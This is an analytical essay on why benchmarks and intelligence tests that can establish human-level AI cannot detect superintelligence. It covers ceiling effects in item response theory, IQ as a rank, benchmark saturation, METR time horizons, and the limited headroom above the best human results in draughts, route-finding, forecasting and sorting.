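# Why tests of human-level intelligence do not extend to superintelligence

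## What a controlled test is, and the argument that it fails above the human range

Researchers judge AI systems mostly by testing them. They collect questions or tasks into a benchmark, score a system's answers, and compare the score with what people get on the same material. The method comes from school examinations and intelligence tests, and it works well enough for finding out whether a system has the ability of an ordinary adult or a trained specialist. It is much less clear that the method can show when a system has gone far beyond the most able people. A test can distinguish two agents only if one can outscore the other. On many tasks that people know how to set and mark, the best people may already do about as well as any agent could, in which case a far more intelligent machine would score about the same.

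### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system with the general ability of a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise. The system must match or exceed the range of a well-educated adult's mental skills and the adult's proficiency in them, but it need not match the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. The paper divides general intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and mathematics, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. Each area counts for 10 percent of the total score. The maximum score, 100 percent, means human level, so a superintelligence would get the same score as a system that only just matched a well-educated adult.

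A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best humans, by any margin. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, sets the threshold at outperforming 100 percent of humans. It grades systems separately on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Its examples of narrow superhuman systems are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. It had no example of the general counterpart, artificial superintelligence.

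In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are poor at much that any individual finds easy. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

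Far outperforming people at chess or protein folding meets only half of that definition, which also requires breadth. Stockfish plays chess far better than people do but cannot write a letter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) rules out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo for the same reason. It also sets a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did, requiring a system to outperform large organised groups of experts. In a 2014 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom made the point about breadth by noting that bats interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators are better at arithmetic, without being superintelligent.

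### The parts of a controlled test

In a controlled test, every agent gets the same tasks, resources and marking, so that the examiner can attribute a difference in score to ability. An example is Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, an exam that medical students take toward a licence in the United States.

USMLE's *Step 2 CK*, the format page of the United States Medical Licensing Examination programme, describes the exam's tasks and conditions. Candidates work through sixteen 30-minute blocks of at most 20 questions each, or at most 320 questions in total, in a single nine-hour session. The exam exists in several forms with different questions, and the examiners correct statistically for small differences in difficulty. They also hold an answer key, the set of answers they count as correct, which exists only because somebody already knows the answers.

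A score means little unless we know how other people score. The human baseline is the measured score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions. For this exam, USMLE (2024) uses 69,661 students from accredited American and Canadian medical schools who took it for the first time between July 2021 and June 2024. In the last of those years, the mean was 249 on a scale from 1 to 300, with a standard deviation of 15.

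The last part is the measurement error. A candidate who sat a second set of questions on the same material would not get exactly the same score, and USMLE puts the standard error of measurement at about 5 points. A comparison of two candidates includes the error in both scores, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. Under USMLE's rule, two candidates probably differ in proficiency if their scores are at least 16 points apart, which is twice that error. A candidate at 250 is in the middle of the baseline group and a candidate at 265 outscored 87 percent of it, but the 15-point difference between them is one point short of the threshold.

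By the same rule, no doctor, human or artificial, could score far enough above 285 for the exam to show a difference, because only 15 points remain. This assumes the error is as large there as elsewhere on the scale. The limit doesn't matter to the examiners, because hardly any student scores that high and they want to know who is fit to treat patients. It would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to use the exam to find out whether a machine was a far better diagnostician than any human.

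In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) apply these parts to comparisons of people with AI systems. People and systems should get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The items should stay private, because a system whose training data included the answers may be repeating them. An independent party should check the tasks and results. The error needs more care than with students, because a generative model can give wildly different results when it repeats a task. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the baseline, and they report the percentage of that sample that the system outperforms.

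That baseline suits the question of human-level AI but is a poor one for superintelligence, because a representative sample contains few, and probably none, of the world's best people at anything. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further scrutiny. Requiring the system to match the highest human score in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Many benchmarks instead publish a single figure for "human performance". *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* objects that a benchmark's makers can raise this figure by testing above-average people. The figure alone therefore does not show whether a system "above human level" has beaten ordinary adults or hand-picked specialists.

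### The argument in five premises

A better choice of people would mend the baseline. The argument that controlled tests fail above the human range goes deeper, and it would stand even if the best people in the world sat every test. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, gives much of it in informal terms (he keeps the word "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans). In numbered form it runs:

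1. A test separates two agents only if their expected scores differ by more than the test's error.
2. The tasks that people can set and mark are mostly tasks that people can already do.
3. On most of these tasks the best people are near the best attainable result.
4. So a superintelligence and a very good human score alike.
5. Where there is more room above the best people, people cannot mark the answer or cannot repeat the trial.

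Premise 4 is inferred from the first three. Premise 5 answers the obvious objection that we could test on harder tasks. If all five premises are true, no controlled test of the usual kind will show that a system is superintelligent.

**Premise 1** is ordinary statistics. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) writes it into a proposed test of superintelligence. The battery consists of families of tasks, and in each family the system's lead over a team of human experts, under identical constraints, yields a margin

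m = (q_A − q_H) / σ,

where q_A is the system's mean score, q_H is the experts' mean score and σ is the standard error of the difference. The system counts as superhuman in a family only if m reaches a threshold such as 2, and a superintelligence must manage this in every family.

When the experts are already good, a flawless system can fail the test. Suppose a family has 100 tasks, each simply right or wrong, and the experts get 98 of them right. A flawless system leads by 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so m is about 1.4 and the system fails. With 200 tasks, of which the experts miss 4, the same lead gives an m just above 2, and the system passes. Premise 1 is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a longer test has a smaller standard error and can detect a small lead. But adding more tasks of the same kind does not reveal how much more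 able the system is, because a system slightly better than the experts and one vastly better could both get everything right.

**Premise 2** follows largely from the parts of the test. An answer key needs someone who knows the answers, and a human baseline needs people who can make a fair attempt at the tasks. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the familiar recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks whose output is easy to grade and which expert humans can do in several hours. The premise says "mostly" because some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can time a program that no human could have written.

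The argument depends most on Premise 3, which is also the premise most open to dispute. It is a claim about the world rather than about tests, so no definition can settle it. It is plainly true for some tasks and plainly false for others. Chess programs, for example, now beat every champion, so the champions were never near the limit. Deciding whether the premise holds for most tasks that people can set and mark requires evidence from each task.

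**Premise 4** applies only to the margin by which a system surpasses the best people within each field. Ordinary tests can still show superhuman breadth. No single person is close to the best in every subject, so a system that equalled the leading specialist in each of a hundred fields would outscore every individual on the whole set. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though one below the bar they use. It would not satisfy Bostrom, who asked for an intellect much smarter than the best in practically every field. Ordinary tests can also refute a claim to superintelligence, since a system that does worse than competent people in several important subjects does not qualify.

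**Premise 5** combines two difficulties. The first, which Manheim describes, is that where top human performance is far short of perfection and no objective measure exists, people cannot be sure their marking rules are right for answers better than their own. The second is that some tests cannot be repeated, which is a problem even when everyone agrees on what a good outcome is. A government gets one attempt at a particular banking crisis. If it follows a machine's advice and the economy recovers, nobody can rerun the crisis with the best human adviser, and a single result leaves the error too large for any comparison.

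### Three faults with different remedies

A test may fail to show that one agent is better than another because the test is too easy, the task has no room for a better result, or the grader is not good enough. Discussions of AI testing often fail to distinguish these causes, although they call for different responses.

Adding up a restaurant bill leaves no room for greater intelligence to improve the answer, because a careful adult already gets the correct total. A calculator is quicker, but a timed test that showed this would be measuring speed. A longer or trickier test about the same bill would not change this. Premise 3 is that this situation is common.

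When answers are marked poorly, a better agent can even score lower. In one of Manheim's examples, an AI system finds cancer on a scan where no human can see any. If the answer key consists of doctors' readings, the examiner counts the finding as a mistake. The task still leaves room for improvement, but the key is wrong. The remedy is a key based on something better than expert opinion, such as a later check on which patients fell ill, if anyone makes one.

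A test is too easy when its answer key is correct and its subject includes harder problems, but its questions leave those problems out. For example, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and science includes problems beyond that level, so we can learn little from a high score about how much further a system could go. Harder questions solve this for as long as someone can write and mark them.

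In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that GPQA was clearly saturated, meaning that leading systems score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. It said the same of many classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. People still do better on some other tasks, such as Epoch AI's informal trial with a furniture manual, in which top models matched only about 40 percent of the parts to the right assembly step. But leading systems have reached the top of the scale on expert-level written tests, and AI already produces work that no exam has an answer key for, such as the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch that Genewein and colleagues list.

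## Why a full score does not show how able an agent is

Psychologists call it a ceiling effect when agents of different ability get the same or nearly the same score because a test has no harder items. It happens with schoolchildren as well as machines. Psychologists can calculate how quickly a test stops being informative about able candidates, and they have a remedy when the candidates are children.

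### How an easy test stops measuring

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many large examinations, puts the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions on a single scale. In its simplest version, which Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, explains step by step, an agent of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

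P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

An agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale has no end in either direction, although Partchev says people usually fall between −3 and +3.

How much we learn from an answer depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. Asking a physicist to add two and three reveals little about her ability, because she is almost certain to get it right. In the model, the information from one item is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. It peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and falls towards zero as success becomes certain. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

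For a test of 100 equally hard items, the formulas give these figures:

| Agent's ability above the items | Expected score out of 100 | Chance of full marks | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50 | practically none | 0.2 |
| 3 units | 95.3 | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 5 units | 99.3 | 51% | 1.2 |
| 7 units | 99.9 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 10 units | 99.995 | 99.5% | 15 |

The agent at 7 units is much more able than the agent at 5, making about one mistake for every seven the other makes. But their expected scores differ by only 0.6 of a mark, and 47 percent of the time both get full marks. The standard errors near the bottom of the table are rough, because the formula is a poor approximation when nearly every answer is right. Even so, the standard error at 7 units is larger than the 2-unit gap between the two agents.

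Results near 99 percent carry very little information about ability, even though their small error bars make them look precise. The score of an agent whose ability matches the items' difficulty would vary by about 5 marks from one such test to another, while the score of the agent at 5 units would vary by only about 0.8.

Lengthening the test to detect a small lead soon becomes impractical. The test would need about 900 items for the expected difference between the agents at 5 and 7 units to reach twice its standard error, and about 134,000 if the agents were at 10 and 12 units. Eight items would be enough if their difficulty lay midway between the two agents, because the weaker agent would get about 27 percent right and the stronger about 73 percent. Some examiners therefore choose each question according to how well the candidate has done so far, which works until they run out of harder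 questions.

The model assumes that the chance of a mistake keeps shrinking as ability rises, which makes tests look better at measuring ability than they are. Real agents also miss questions because of carelessness, odd wording or a wrong answer key. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too. If a test contains a few such questions, the highest realistic score is a little below 100 percent, and the last few marks may have little to do with ability.

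### A full score has no best estimate

The usual way to estimate ability is to find the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For a score of 99 out of 100 on the test above, this value is about 4.6 units above the difficulty of the items. A score of 100 has no such value, because a higher θ always makes full marks more probable. An agent 5 units above the items would get full marks 51 percent of the time, an agent at 7 units 91 percent, and an agent at 10 units 99.5 percent. Partchev therefore gives the estimate for a perfect score as plus infinity.

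A full score, such as a child's full marks in a spelling test, sets a lower limit on ability but no upper limit. An agent 3.5 units above the items would get all 100 right only about one time in twenty, so a full score is fairly good evidence of an ability at least that high. It is also compatible with an ability 6 or 60 units above the items.

Examiners need to report a finite ability for a perfect score, so they choose one by convention. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight such conventions (the Rasch model is another name for the one-parameter model). The first treats a perfect score as if the candidate had lost half a mark, which gives an ability of about 5.3 units on the 100-item test. Subtracting a third of a mark instead gives 5.7. Wright considers most of the differences between the conventions too small to matter, which is true for ordinary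 candidates.

But all eight assume, as Wright states openly, that nobody would have given the candidate this test unless it was roughly suitable, so a candidate with a perfect score is probably only slightly above the test's range. That assumption is sensible for a pupil sitting an exam for her own year, but it is in dispute when the candidate might be a superintelligence. The half-mark convention would give the same estimate, 5.3, for an agent 6 units above the items and an agent 60 units above them.

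### IQ is a rank

An IQ score is a rank in a population, so the IQ scale does not continue past the human range as a thermometer scale continues past the hottest day on record. People sometimes describe a superintelligence as a machine with an IQ of 200, or 1,000, which wrongly suggests that it does.

Test makers give an IQ test to a sample of people, rank the results, and convert the ranks to scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 1 person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is two standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 32,000 scores 160 or higher. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. About 1 person in 76 billion would reach it, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive.

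If IQ is calculated from rank, the most intelligent of some 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, however far ahead of the second person she was. A superintelligence added to the ranking would come first and get practically the same score. An IQ of 300 would correspond to 1 person in about 10^40, but no such population exists, and we could not infer from that rarity what the agent could do.

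Even scores well below 195 depend heavily on the assumed curve. A sample of a few thousand people probably includes no one who is 1 in a million, so the test maker has no direct evidence of how such a person would do.

Some parts of an intelligence test have units of their own, such as the number of digits someone can repeat backwards or a reaction time in milliseconds. These scales continue past the best human, but they measure narrow skills. A cheap computer can reverse a million digits without being intelligent in any other respect. Digit span is useful for testing people because it correlates with their other mental abilities, and we have no reason to expect the same correlation in a machine.

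IQ was originally a ratio rather than a rank. It was a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, multiplied by 100, so an 8-year-old who did as well as the average 12-year-old had an IQ of 150. This at least compared the child with older children. The ratio did not work for adults because average test scores stop rising with age, and an ordinary person does not perform like a genius at any age.

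### Testing children with exams for older pupils

Examiners still test very able children by comparing them with older people. A 12-year-old who gets everything right on a test for 12-year-olds may find an exam for 17-year-olds difficult, and her score on that exam will be a better measure of her ability. Lubinski (1994) calls this out-of-level testing. In terms of the model above, the examiner replaces items far below the child's ability with items close to it.

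The best-known example is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, planning to follow its participants for 50 years. The study gave children the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for pupils four or five years older. Few of the children had been taught algebra. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts. The study used the SAT to identify four of these cohorts in the seventh grade, at about age 12 or 13, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. The fifth consisted of students in highly selective graduate programmes in science and engineering.

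The harder exam, the SAT, separated children who would all have scored near the top of a test for their own age. Kell (2013) followed up 320 people whose mathematical or verbal SAT scores before age 13 put them in the top 1 in 10,000 for reasoning ability. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) had earlier compared members of this group whose strengths were mathematical with those whose strengths were verbal. Neither study would have been possible with an exam on which all 320 got full marks.

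Four decades later, participants in two of the cohorts had produced 7,572 refereed articles, 85 books and 681 patents, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, according to *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2015). These totals are imperfect evidence about the exam, because SMPY also worked on educational programmes for gifted children, and a child who knows at 12 that she is exceptional may get opportunities that an equally able child who doesn't know it will miss. Lubinski makes a more relevant claim in Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), which is that differences in creative potential are visible at 13 even among highly gifted children. If he is right, children above the ceiling of the ordinary tests differed in ways that mattered but that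 those tests could not measure.

SMPY could test 12-year-olds with the SAT only because adults had written the test and knew the answers, and 17-year-olds had been taking it for several years, so a 12-year-old's score had an established meaning. An AI system that is already above the best adults in a subject can't be tested this way, because there is no more able group to write the test and provide scores for comparison.

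A team of specialists with a month to work can answer questions that no individual could answer in an afternoon, so it can partly substitute for the older group when a system is being compared with individuals. This extends the scale only by as much as the team is better than its members, after which the test reaches the same limit. Alternatively, a more advanced AI system could write the questions and supply the answers. But the examiners would then face the original problem again, because they would need a way to establish that the second system was more able than the first and that its answers were right.

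### How many AI benchmarks still separate the best systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic count of saturated AI benchmarks. It draws on 61 reports by major AI developers and on widely cited benchmarks from the research literature, filtered to 60 text-based benchmarks with usable results. For each benchmark, it checks whether the scores distinguish the top five models from one another.

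Their index compares the gap between the first and the fifth model with the error in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

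So the leading models were hard to distinguish on nearly half of the benchmarks. The exact proportion is only a rough guide, because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. They replace the number of questions with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, so a benchmark of 400 questions counts as if it had 20. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on that benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92 percent. The saturation index is 0.86 (high) with the square root, but 0.05 (low) if all 400 questions count. When Akhtar and colleagues gave every question its full weight, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

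The index measures only whether the five best models' scores are close together, so it can be high even when all five score 40 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call that situation stagnation and reserve the term saturation for benchmarks where scores are also near the highest attainable, but they admit that the two are often hard to separate. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have many questions that no current model can answer, and better models' scores would spread out again on those.

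Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as expected, because the number of questions is part of the saturation formula. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated (54.5 percent of those over five years old, against 42.9 percent of those under two), but the difference was not statistically significant. A new benchmark therefore cannot be relied on to stay unsaturated. Epoch AI gives the example of GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a very large amount of text. The best scores on it were below 40 percent until Anthropic reported 80 percent for a single new model, Claude Mythos.

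None of this shows that the leading systems are superintelligent, or that they are equally able. A benchmark can saturate at the level of a schoolchild or of a professor. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may even be good news, if the benchmark covered a well-defined skill and the systems have mastered it. The count does show that AI researchers now routinely have to replace their tests to keep ranking systems.

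### Longer tasks, and many benchmarks on one scale

One way to make tasks harder is to make them longer. Epoch AI recommends this as one replacement for old-style reasoning benchmarks. For example, it suggests asking a system to write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) as efficient as the ones people use.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has built a measure on this idea. It works out how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a system's successes and failures, much like the curve in item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50 percent. A system with a time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two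 hours.

Unlike IQ, hours are not a rank, and unlike percentages, they have no maximum, because there is always a longer task. But the 50 percent point is only well measured if the collection includes tasks the system often fails. Very long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to time, because timing them means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. METR has few such tasks, and it has estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it.

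If a system completes five out of five very long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 55 percent, because a system with that rate would complete all five about one time in twenty. The rate could also be close to 100 percent, in which case the system's time horizon would be much longer than any task in the collection. The curve will still give an estimate of the time horizon, but that estimate depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape beyond the longest task.

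The measure also has a limit that more money would not remove. It rates a task by how long a human takes to do it, so it can't rate a problem that nobody has ever solved. A time horizon can show that a system does months of skilled work, but it can't measure how able a system is if it does what no amount of skilled work has achieved.

Another approach is to combine existing benchmarks. According to Partchev, one of the main attractions of item response theory is that examiners can give different people different questions and still get comparable estimates of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this to AI. It treats each benchmark roughly as a single test question, with a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability), and gives each system a single capability number. It fits all these numbers together to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. No system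 has to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap in which benchmarks the systems take.

As a simplified example of how the overlap works, suppose an older system scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 12 percent on a hard one. By the simple formula from the start of this section, it is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, so we can tell from its scores that the benchmarks are 4 units apart. If a newer system scores 88 percent on the hard benchmark, it is 2 units above that benchmark and therefore 6 above the easy one. Its score on the easy benchmark would be about 99.8 percent, and nobody could have worked out its position from that score with any confidence.

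In this way researchers can compare systems that are years apart and have no useful test in common. But once a system answers everything on the hardest benchmark, its best-fitting capability number has no upper limit, just as with a full score on a single test. Adding more easy benchmarks makes the lower part of the scale more reliable but does not improve the top. Measuring the best system on the index requires a harder benchmark that the system partly fails.

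It is also unclear what a single capability score measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public language model leaderboard. When he used the standard method that psychologists apply to human abilities, he found one dominant factor behind the scores, which appeared to reflect mainly the size of the models. He did not study Epoch's index, and the leaderboard covers only part of the field, but his result is a reason for caution about treating one number as a measure of general intelligence. If scores rise together because developers keep building larger models, the common factor may reflect how the models were built more than what they can do, and it is weak evidence of how they would perform on tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

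All of these methods need a supply of tasks that the best systems sometimes fail and that somebody can mark. Researchers can look for such tasks among problems that no person has solved, as Epoch AI has begun to do in mathematics. Whether they will find enough depends partly on how much room there is to improve on the best human results.

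## Headroom: how much better than the best human a result can be

The headroom of a task is the gap between the best human result on it and the best result that any agent could attain. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful adult draws every game against a perfect opponent and no intelligence could do better. Harder questions remove a ceiling effect, but noughts and crosses can't be made harder, so an examiner who wants to find a superintelligence has to choose another task.

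Headroom is also different from the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that this range is wide. Chess ratings, for example, run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion. But a wide range among people does not show how far performance could rise above the human level, and AI Impacts leaves that question open. Beginners lose badly to champions at both chess and draughts, but only chess turned out to have much room above its champions.

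We can measure headroom directly only if we know the best attainable result or can prove a limit on it. When headroom is known to be small, it is usually because people can reach the optimum, chance decides part of the outcome, or many people have spent a long time improving the result.

### Tasks with a reachable optimum

A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Draughts (checkers in North America) is far harder, with about 500 billion billion possible positions, but its greatest player, the American mathematician Marion Tinsley, still came close to perfection. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007).

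Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work in 1989 on Chinook, a program meant to challenge Tinsley for the world title. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. The 1994 rematch opened with six draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness and died eight months later, so the two matches left open which of them was better. Schaeffer and colleagues write that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player, but its results against the best of them hardly showed this. In January 1995 it had defended its title against Don Lafferty, whom its programmers considered the second-best human, with one win and 31 draws.

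Schaeffer's group then set out to determine the result of perfect play. Working backwards from finished games, their programs computed whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, a loss or a draw. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached a position whose result was known. The search could skip most positions, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

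*Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) reported that the computation finished in April 2007, after 18 and a half years. Checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Chinook now has a strategy that never loses from the starting position, whichever colour it plays.

Grandmasters had believed for decades that draughts was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof that it is with published human analysis, they found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. Human knowledge was less reliable away from the main lines. While preparing for the 1994 match, the Chinook team had corrected several hundred positions in a library of openings taken largely from the published literature, and in most of them one side had missed a move that would have drawn.

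So the best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw, and Tinsley would usually have managed one. Against people, a stronger player can still gain something by making mistakes more likely. Chinook's programmers had it choose the drawn positions in which its opponent was most likely to go wrong. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, then the official world champion, with three wins, nine draws and no losses. It had announced all three of the games it won as draws before Oldbury made his mistakes. A superintelligence that understood its human opponents well might win more games against them than a program that only played perfectly. But each of those wins would require a human mistake, and Tinsley made very few.

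Draughts has an expert literature more than a century old, but ordinary people with almost no preparation come close to the optimum in the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With n points there are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, which is 181,440 for 10 points and about 6 × 10^16 for 20. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reviews two experiments in which people saw the points on paper and drew a route by eye, with at most five minutes for each problem. On 10-point problems, the average route was 3.8 percent longer than the shortest possible one, and on every problem the best of the 45 participants' routes was optimal. On 20-point problems, the average route was 6.3 percent too long, and the best of 20 participants' routes was 1.5 percent too long.

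The best route on each problem could come from a different person. MacGregor and colleagues report that someone who did well on one problem was no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. On the small problems, therefore, the headroom was probably close to 4 percent over any one participant but zero over the best attempt in the group. The best answer that anyone gave to each question is a much harder standard for a machine than the answers of the best person.

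Headroom increases with the size of the problem. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) gave 40 people problems of 10 to 120 points. The percentage by which people's routes exceeded the estimated shortest route rose with the number of points and levelled off at about 11 percent for problems with more than 70 points. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the estimated route can be longer than the actual shortest one.

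That 11 percent is the headroom above volunteers who spent three or four minutes on each of the largest problems, and it overstates the headroom above people who try harder. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, gave 28 people unlimited attempts at each of 28 problems and told them the length of each route they drew. They practised for 2.6 hours on average, and their last routes were significantly shorter than their first. One of them found the optimal route for one of the harder problems on the sixteenth attempt. The improvement slowed as people seemed to run out of ideas, but some of the headroom in the other experiments evidently came from allowing only one attempt.

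Headroom probably also depends on how a problem is presented. Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, attribute human performance on the classic problem mainly to perception. In their account, people see clusters of points, plan a rough route between the clusters and then refine it. People given a table of distances instead of a picture could not see the clusters and would presumably do worse. The optimum would be the same, so the headroom would be larger.

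Everyday routing problems are often small. *Vaximap*, a paper about software that plans routes for vaccinating housebound patients, uses measurements by Dry and colleagues to estimate how much distance the software saves. Most of the routes had 25 stops or fewer, and a person's route of that size would be less than 5 percent longer than the software's. The software also saves nurses planning time, but even a far more intelligent planner could not shorten a route that is already the shortest.

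### Outcomes that depend on chance

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent, and another forecaster says 60 percent. A common way to mark them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If p is the true chance and q is the stated probability, the expected score is

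p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and the forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22. The first part of the formula, which is 0.21 here, reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. The remaining 0.01 comes from the second forecaster's error and is all the headroom above that forecaster.

A single question cannot show this difference. If the event happens, the perfect forecaster scores better by 0.07, and if it doesn't, worse by 0.13. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09, nine times its average. An examiner would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a test with the conventional 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a difference between equally good forecasters. If the weaker forecaster said 65 percent, the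 examiner would need about 2,600. Ten questions about one election would not count as ten, because their outcomes are related.

The better forecast may still be valuable when the headroom in the score is small. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when the event happens, the perfect forecaster, who knows that the event has a 70 percent chance, earns 10 cents on average by buying it, a return of about 17 percent.

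The example also assumes that 70 percent is the best forecast anyone could give, but people may have missed evidence that a more able forecaster would use. Suppose a superintelligence could divide these questions into a large group in which the event happens 95 percent of the time and a smaller group in which it happens 5 percent of the time. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.05, against 0.21 for a human who says 70 percent every time, and about 17 questions would be enough to tell the two forecasters apart. The headroom in forecasting therefore depends on how much of our uncertainty comes from our own ignorance rather than from chance in the events. The best human scores alone cannot settle this, and actual forecasting records give only indirect evidence.

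For some systems, there are good reasons to think much of the uncertainty would remain. Weather forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in those measurements grow the further ahead they forecast. If the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A superintelligence could make better use of the existing measurements, but it could not work out the missing ones by reasoning alone.

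*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses this limit and applies similar reasoning to human societies. It quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. The paper still concludes that such limits would restrict AI little in practice, because the existence of a limit doesn't imply that people are anywhere near it. I think this inference is valid, so an argument that chaos leaves little headroom needs a separate measurement of how close people are to the limit.

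In other tasks, chance makes an agent's ability harder to detect, but the ability still helps. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because the best moves in both reliably improve the odds of success but do not guarantee it. A much better poker player may lose to a much worse one over an evening and still win over a year. Generals are harder to compare this way because they cannot fight the same war hundreds of times.

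### Results that many people have already improved

Some results leave little room for improvement because a great many people have worked on them. Sorting a list is an example, and mathematicians can prove how close the standard method is to the limit. Suppose a program can only compare two items at a time to find which is larger. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A million items can be in 1,000,000! orders, and telling them all apart takes at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. This is a proven bound, a limit that no solution can beat and that may itself be unattainable. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 18.95 million comparisons. That is within 2.5 percent of the bound, so no superintelligence sorting by comparisons could improve on its worst case by more than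 that.

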